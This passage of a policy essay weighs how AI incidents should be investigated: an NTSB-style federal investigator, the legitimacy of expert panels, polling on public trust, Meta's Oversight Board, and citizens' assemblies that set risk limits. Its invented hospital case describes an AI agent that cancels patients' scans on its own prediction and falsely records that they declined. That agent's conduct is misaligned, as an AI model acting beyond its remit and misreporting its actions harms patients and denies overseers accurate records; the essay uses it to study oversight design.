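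After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, and staff able to examine the AI systems involved. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

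They would limit this power in several ways. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies didn't face several investigations at once.

Their comparison with plane crashes is strongest on access. An investigator with these powers could have asked how training produced the agents' behaviour, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded. The investigator could also have demanded tests on the encrypted model and questioned staff without being limited to an approved list. But the investigator could not have recovered the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July, before anyone outside the company knew there was something to investigate. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't fill this gap, because its five-year retention rule covers assessment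 reports and their supporting materials, not logs in general.

Cost is the weakest objection. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year investigating accidents in every form of transport. METR alone raised about half that in commitments over six months, and Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more on evaluation. Illinois's law already makes developers pay fees that cover the cost of running it, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

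Finding staff would be harder. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, far less than experienced AI researchers can earn at a developer. Congress could allow higher pay, and the NTSB's party system would let the agency use the developer's engineers to establish facts. The agency could also hire METR, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times. In an investigation of Anthropic, METR's staff might have to decide whether their own earlier verdicts were wrong. The agency would therefore need at least a small permanent team that had never worked on the company's reviews.

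Political control is the most serious objection. The government dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in one day, and Alvin Brown lost his job at the NTSB despite its legal protection. A president who is close to a developer could appoint a passive investigator, while one who dislikes the developer could use subpoenas to punish it. Congress can reduce this danger by writing duties into the law instead of relying on members' job security. If the law required an investigation after certain incidents and a public factual report within, say, 60 days, a failure to act would at least be visible and perhaps open to challenge in court.

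The single agency that Arnold and Llerena prefer would make this problem worse. Duplicate investigations waste time, but if one investigator gives up or loses its members, another can continue. States can already compel evidence through lawsuits such as California's, although a lawsuit is slow and aims to prove a violation rather than explain an accident. Congress can also investigate, and its committees can issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party group of House members, which lacks that power, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents using its contacts in industry and government. It would be safer to give the federal agency first claim on evidence while still letting states and Congress investigate.

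The last objection is that companies will volunteer less information if their disclosures lead to subpoenas. A company that expected a hostile investigation might put less effort into finding incidents, or let its lawyers decide what staff write down.

Aviation shows that a powerful investigator and candid reporting can exist together. Airlines must report accidents, and pilots and other staff can voluntarily report their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential programme that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The programme receives around 100,000 reports a year.

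AI companies might respond less well than pilots, because a company can lose sales over a report even if it carries no legal penalty. But Congress could copy the main incentives by requiring companies to report serious incidents, reducing penalties for those that a company finds and discloses itself, and keeping the investigator's conclusions out of damages suits. Some voluntary sharing would probably still disappear, but developers were already free to withhold those records, and the investigator could demand records that no developer has yet offered.

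## Whether the public has reason to accept an expert panel's findings

Legal powers can give investigators access to the records, but they don't give the public a reason to accept the findings. Political scientists have long argued over a similar problem in the European Union, where officials few voters could name make decisions for hundreds of millions of people.

### Three grounds for accepting a decision

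In 1999 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people might accept a decision: they had a say in it, usually through elections (input legitimacy), or it produces good results (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010). In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), Schmidt and Wood judge that process by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

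| Ground | What an expert-only panel can offer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the people affected had a say | An indirect mandate, if a legislature created it | Any direct say for those people over the questions or the acceptable risk |
| Throughput: the procedure was fair and open | Declared interests, published methods and dissents | Full openness, because the records are confidential |
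| Output: the results were good | Correct findings, which planted cases can partly test | Power to make the developer repair anything |

Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or that participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure can't make up for poor results or a lack of participation, although bad procedure can discredit both good results and participation. For example, a panel that misses a break-in has failed even if its members declared every interest. If it finds the break-in but hides a member's job talks with the developer, people have a reason to doubt the finding, even if it is correct.

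The public's best reason to accept an expert-only panel's findings is the panel's results, but these may be hard to see, because a successful review often means that an accident didn't happen. The argument that the public had a say in the panel's work is weak unless elected politicians appointed the panel or set the standard it applies.

Researchers can find out whether people accept a panel by asking them, but good reason to accept it depends on the panel's conduct and on these three grounds.

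### An experiment on who should judge

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people accept a decision about removing a Facebook post more readily when experts make it. The researchers collected 58 real posts that might break the rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 users which ones should be removed, and chose nine that divided opinion.

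The 93 participants in the main study were US Facebook users, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Each saw four content moderation decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. The researchers randomly chose the posts and whether participants were told each one had stayed up or been taken down. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

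For each decision, participants rated five statements about the process from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with how it had handled the decision, that it could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should be the authority making such decisions. The total could range from 5 to 25.

| Comparison | Difference in total score |
|---|---|
| Expert panel compared with algorithm | 1.8 points higher |
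| Expert panel compared with jury | 1.7 points higher |
| Expert panel compared with contractor | 1.0 point higher, which could be chance |
| Full agreement with the outcome compared with full disagreement | About 7.4 points higher |

The jury did not come first, although the researchers had expected it to because it was more democratic. Among participants, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody would vet them properly.

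People's scores depended far more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. Each step up the five-step agreement scale added 1.9 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. Agreement alone explained about 27% of the variation in scores. The experts' advantage was about the same for welcome and unwelcome decisions, so it could reduce people's objections but was much too small to cancel them.

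Participants knew almost nothing about the experts. Half of those who found the panel the most trustworthy cited its training or knowledge, but only 8% of those who found it the most impartial mentioned its independence. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Much of the panel's advantage may therefore have come from the word "expert", and that is a poor reason to accept a decision.

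The results apply only partly to log review. Reading logs takes more technical skill than judging a Facebook post, so people would probably prefer experts at least as strongly. But the public can't read a confidential transcript and form its own opinion, as Facebook users could with a post. People would have to judge a panel's conclusion by what they already thought of AI or of the company. Those who distrust a developer might reject a report that clears it, whoever wrote it.

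Pan and colleagues also studied only the enforcement of existing rules, so their results don't show whether people would let experts decide how much risk is acceptable, which is closer to writing the rules. The sample was small and better educated than the US population. One of the nine posts was included by mistake. Leaving it out barely changed the size of the effects but weakened the statistical evidence for them.

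### Whom people say they trust with AI

Respondents to surveys about AI usually rank independent experts first, but the results depend heavily on the wording. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported a 2025 Gallup survey on who should test AI systems. Fathom's *New Poll* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about trust more generally. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked people to choose between the government and Anthropic, or say they didn't know enough.

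| Survey of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, national sample, 2025 | Who should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Fathom, national sample, reported April 2026 | Whom do you trust to lead the AI transition? | Independent experts 71%; tech companies 61%; federal agencies 51%; elected officials 37% |
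| Verasight, 1,690 people, June 2026 | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%; Anthropic 14%; not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Navigator Research, national sample, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%; a new federal agency 33%; AI companies 21%; an international body 21%; none of those listed 17% |

The table paraphrases the questions from Vigers and Lall, Fathom and Navigator. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI products, so it has an interest in this result, but Gallup and Navigator also found that independent experts ranked first. An earlier Fathom survey (2025) found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI. The rise to 71% may partly reflect the change in wording from governing AI to leading a transition.

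None of these questions specified who would choose or pay the experts. People who say they trust "independent experts" may be imagining someone the AI company under review neither picked nor pays. That would exclude Accenture at Anthropic and possibly the assessors at OpenAI, so the 2026 reviewers can't assume that 71% of Americans trust them.

The answers also depend on the options offered. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The list did not include independent experts, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat that answer as having no opinion, although some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Public-private and multinational partnerships were the most popular of the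 listed institutions.

An institution's popularity is weak evidence of its merit. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. But the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put technology companies first.

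Trust in government seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Verasight found that Republicans were the most likely to trust the government over Anthropic, at 38%. Many people might stop trusting a reviewer appointed by one president after the next election. This is a good argument for limiting each party's share of the seats on a panel, as the accident investigators do.

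Most of this evidence is American. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical. TechRound reports that 89% of respondents in UK polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

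Meta's Oversight Board is an example of an expert panel that a company set up itself and tried to make independent. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the first 20 members in 2020, including law professors, journalists and a former Danish prime minister. The company chose four co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose the other 16.

Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, so it couldn't take the money back if it disliked a ruling. The company, now called Meta, added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member votes. These terms protect members better than an ordinary fee would, but Meta still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

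Meta's Oversight Board has limited powers. Meta must obey its ruling on whether a particular post stays up, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to reply, normally within 60 days. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the board had decided 20 cases. It overruled Meta in 14 of them, so its members were evidently willing to disagree with the company that had created their jobs.

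Meta has generally obeyed the board's binding rulings. By the board's own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on most of its recommendations, though it might have made some of those changes anyway. Unlike the rulings, the recommendations can be rejected. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

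The board has also struggled to get information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year the press revealed that Facebook gave prominent users special treatment under a programme called cross-check, and the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about it. In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its rules on hateful speech, which the board later criticised as hasty.

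In *Meta's Oversight Board* (2022), David Wong and Luciano Floridi credited the board with making moderation more transparent and being willing to overrule Meta, but thought its jurisdiction and impact were limited. Pan and colleagues say that such a board may be tempted to compromise in controversial cases to protect its reputation. Participants in their study preferred expert panels in general, but that doesn't establish that this board improved Meta's reputation.

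An AI developer could solve much of the problem of pay by copying the trust. It would also need to give the panel a right to see records and binding power over something important, such as publication. Otherwise the panel could be independent in its small area while the company made the larger decisions without it.

### Assessors whom the company approves

In November 2026, Mother Jones criticized OpenAI's assessors partly over this kind of control, objecting that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of the teams. It also found it telling that the assessments were called "collaborations".

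There is no public evidence that OpenAI's approval changed who did the work or what they found. A company has good reason to check people who will see its models, but outsiders can't tell whether those checks exclude security risks or critics.

English courts can set a decision aside because it appears unfair. In the 1920s, magistrates in Sussex convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after retiring to consider the case with their clerk, whose law firm was acting against the man in a claim over the same crash. The magistrates said the clerk hadn't discussed the case with them. The High Court quashed the conviction anyway, because justice must also be seen to be done.

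Courts can disqualify any magistrate who looks compromised because another can rehear the case. The AI field has too few reviewers to do the same, but a developer could at least publish how many proposed assessors it rejected and why. If it rejected none, or rejected two because they failed security checks, much of the suspicion about the panel's selection would go away.

The experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that people care about ties to the company when they notice them. A quarter of participants thought that paid contractors would carry out Facebook's agenda, but only 2% said this of the experts. The short descriptions gave participants little reason to wonder who had chosen the experts. If people trust a panel only because they don't know the company approved its members, they could stop trusting it as soon as they find out.

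### Ways to include the public

Better rules on appointment would improve the procedure but still leave the people affected without a say. A citizens' assembly gives some of them a say. The organisers invite people at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other respects. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations.

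Climate Assembly UK, for example, wrote to 30,000 households in 2019. About 1,750 people volunteered, and 108 took part. The draw among volunteers could correct for age or education, but not for every way in which the 6% who volunteered differed from everyone else.

Research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, include lay members alongside the experts. US rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no other tie to the institution, though one person can fill both roles. In the UK, at least a third of the members are lay people. Lay members are often well placed to say whether a patient would understand a consent form.

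A lay member of an AI panel could similarly ask whether the panel's report answers the question users care about. But one or two people can't represent the public, and they may defer to specialists. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed people who served on US ethics committees and found that it was often unclear whom the community members were supposed to represent.

In a third design, a citizens' assembly recommends how much risk is acceptable, an elected government or its regulator adopts a limit, and an expert panel determines whether a system stays within it. This resembles the proposal that governments set the level of risk, but it gives the people affected a more direct part in choosing it. The government still has to adopt the limit because the assembly is not elected.

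### An invented case: the lost appointments

Suppose an AI agent manages appointments for a group of hospitals. It cancels some patients' scans because it predicts they are unlikely to come, and falsely records that they declined. Some of these patients then arrive for their scans.

Before the hospitals began using the agent, the health regulator asked an assembly of 50 people how many lost appointments would be tolerable. Over three weekends, its members learned that the agent would cut the average wait for a scan by nine days, that human clerks lose about five appointments in every 100,000, and that a lost scan appointment can delay a cancer diagnosis.

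Most members decided that the agent should do no worse than the clerks. After hearing from patients who had trouble with earlier booking systems, they added that no group of patients should lose more than ten appointments in 100,000. Fourteen members wanted stricter limits, and the assembly published their reasons. The regulator adopted the majority's two limits.

After the incident, an expert panel searches the logs of two million bookings.

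| Patients | Bookings | Lost appointments found | Rate per 100,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who need an interpreter | 300,000 | 48 | 16 | 10 |
| All others | 1,700,000 | 32 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 80 | 4 | 5 |

The agent has clearly broken the limit for patients who need an interpreter, since any cases the search missed would only raise the rate. Whether it met the overall limit depends on what share of the lost appointments the panel found. If the panel found 90% of them, the true total is about 89, or 4.4 in 100,000. If it found less than 80%, the total is over 100 and the agent has broken that limit too. The panel therefore has to test how completely its search finds lost appointments before it can report that the agent met the overall limit.

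The experts never had to decide whether 16 lost appointments in 100,000 was tolerable. Without the assembly's limits, they might have compared the agent with the clerks overall and approved it.

The logs also contain false statements that patients had declined, which the assembly never discussed. The panel should report how often this happened but shouldn't invent a limit for it. Instead, the regulator could recall a dozen assembly members for an evening to discuss it. The developer offers to have a person confirm every cancellation, which would add two days to everyone's wait. Experts can test whether this would work, but the assembly and the regulator should decide whether it is worth the longer wait.

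The division isn't perfect. Someone had to define a lost appointment and decide which groups to compare, and the experts who briefed the assembly could have influenced the limits it set through the examples they chose. Publishing the briefings and letting members call their own witnesses would reduce that influence.

### Objections to involving the public

An assembly that sets limits raises little concern about secrecy, because its members don't need to see any logs. Letting lay members read the records raises more concern, but ordinary people already handle secret evidence on US federal grand juries. Each jury has 16 to 23 citizens who hear evidence in private, and a judge can punish a juror who reveals it. A copy of an unreleased model would be far more tempting to steal than most grand jury evidence, so lay members could read transcripts on the developer's premises without getting access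 to the model.

A better objection is that assemblies are slow. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between late 2016 and spring 2017, and Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took four weeks from agreement to publication. An assembly is too slow for an investigation like that, but it can set limits before anything goes wrong. It would have to revisit them as agents gained new abilities, probably at least once a year. The cost seems manageable, since Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, slightly more than Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a single basic audit.

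The participants in the Facebook experiment who doubted jurors' competence had a reasonable concern. It would apply even more to a jury that had to interpret an agent's transcript, but much less to one that had to set a limit. In Ireland, 99 members of the public heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. This suggests citizens can reach a conclusion on a difficult subject that the wider public will accept, although it can't show that the conclusion was right.

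Low awareness limits how much any of these designs can increase public acceptance. More than half of respondents in Verasight's survey didn't know enough to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic, and few people would follow an assembly's work on acceptable error rates. Pan and colleagues note that companies' efforts to build legitimacy work only if users know about them. Still, an assembly that hardly anyone has heard of could give people a good reason to accept a limit, and they could examine that reason once an incident made them care.

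Publicity can also backfire if the government ignores the result. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 French citizens on climate policy and promised to pass on what they proposed "without filter". He accepted all but three of their 149 proposals, but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. In February 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. A regulator that asks citizens to set a limit on AI risk should therefore commit in advance to adopting the limit or publishing its reasons for refusing.
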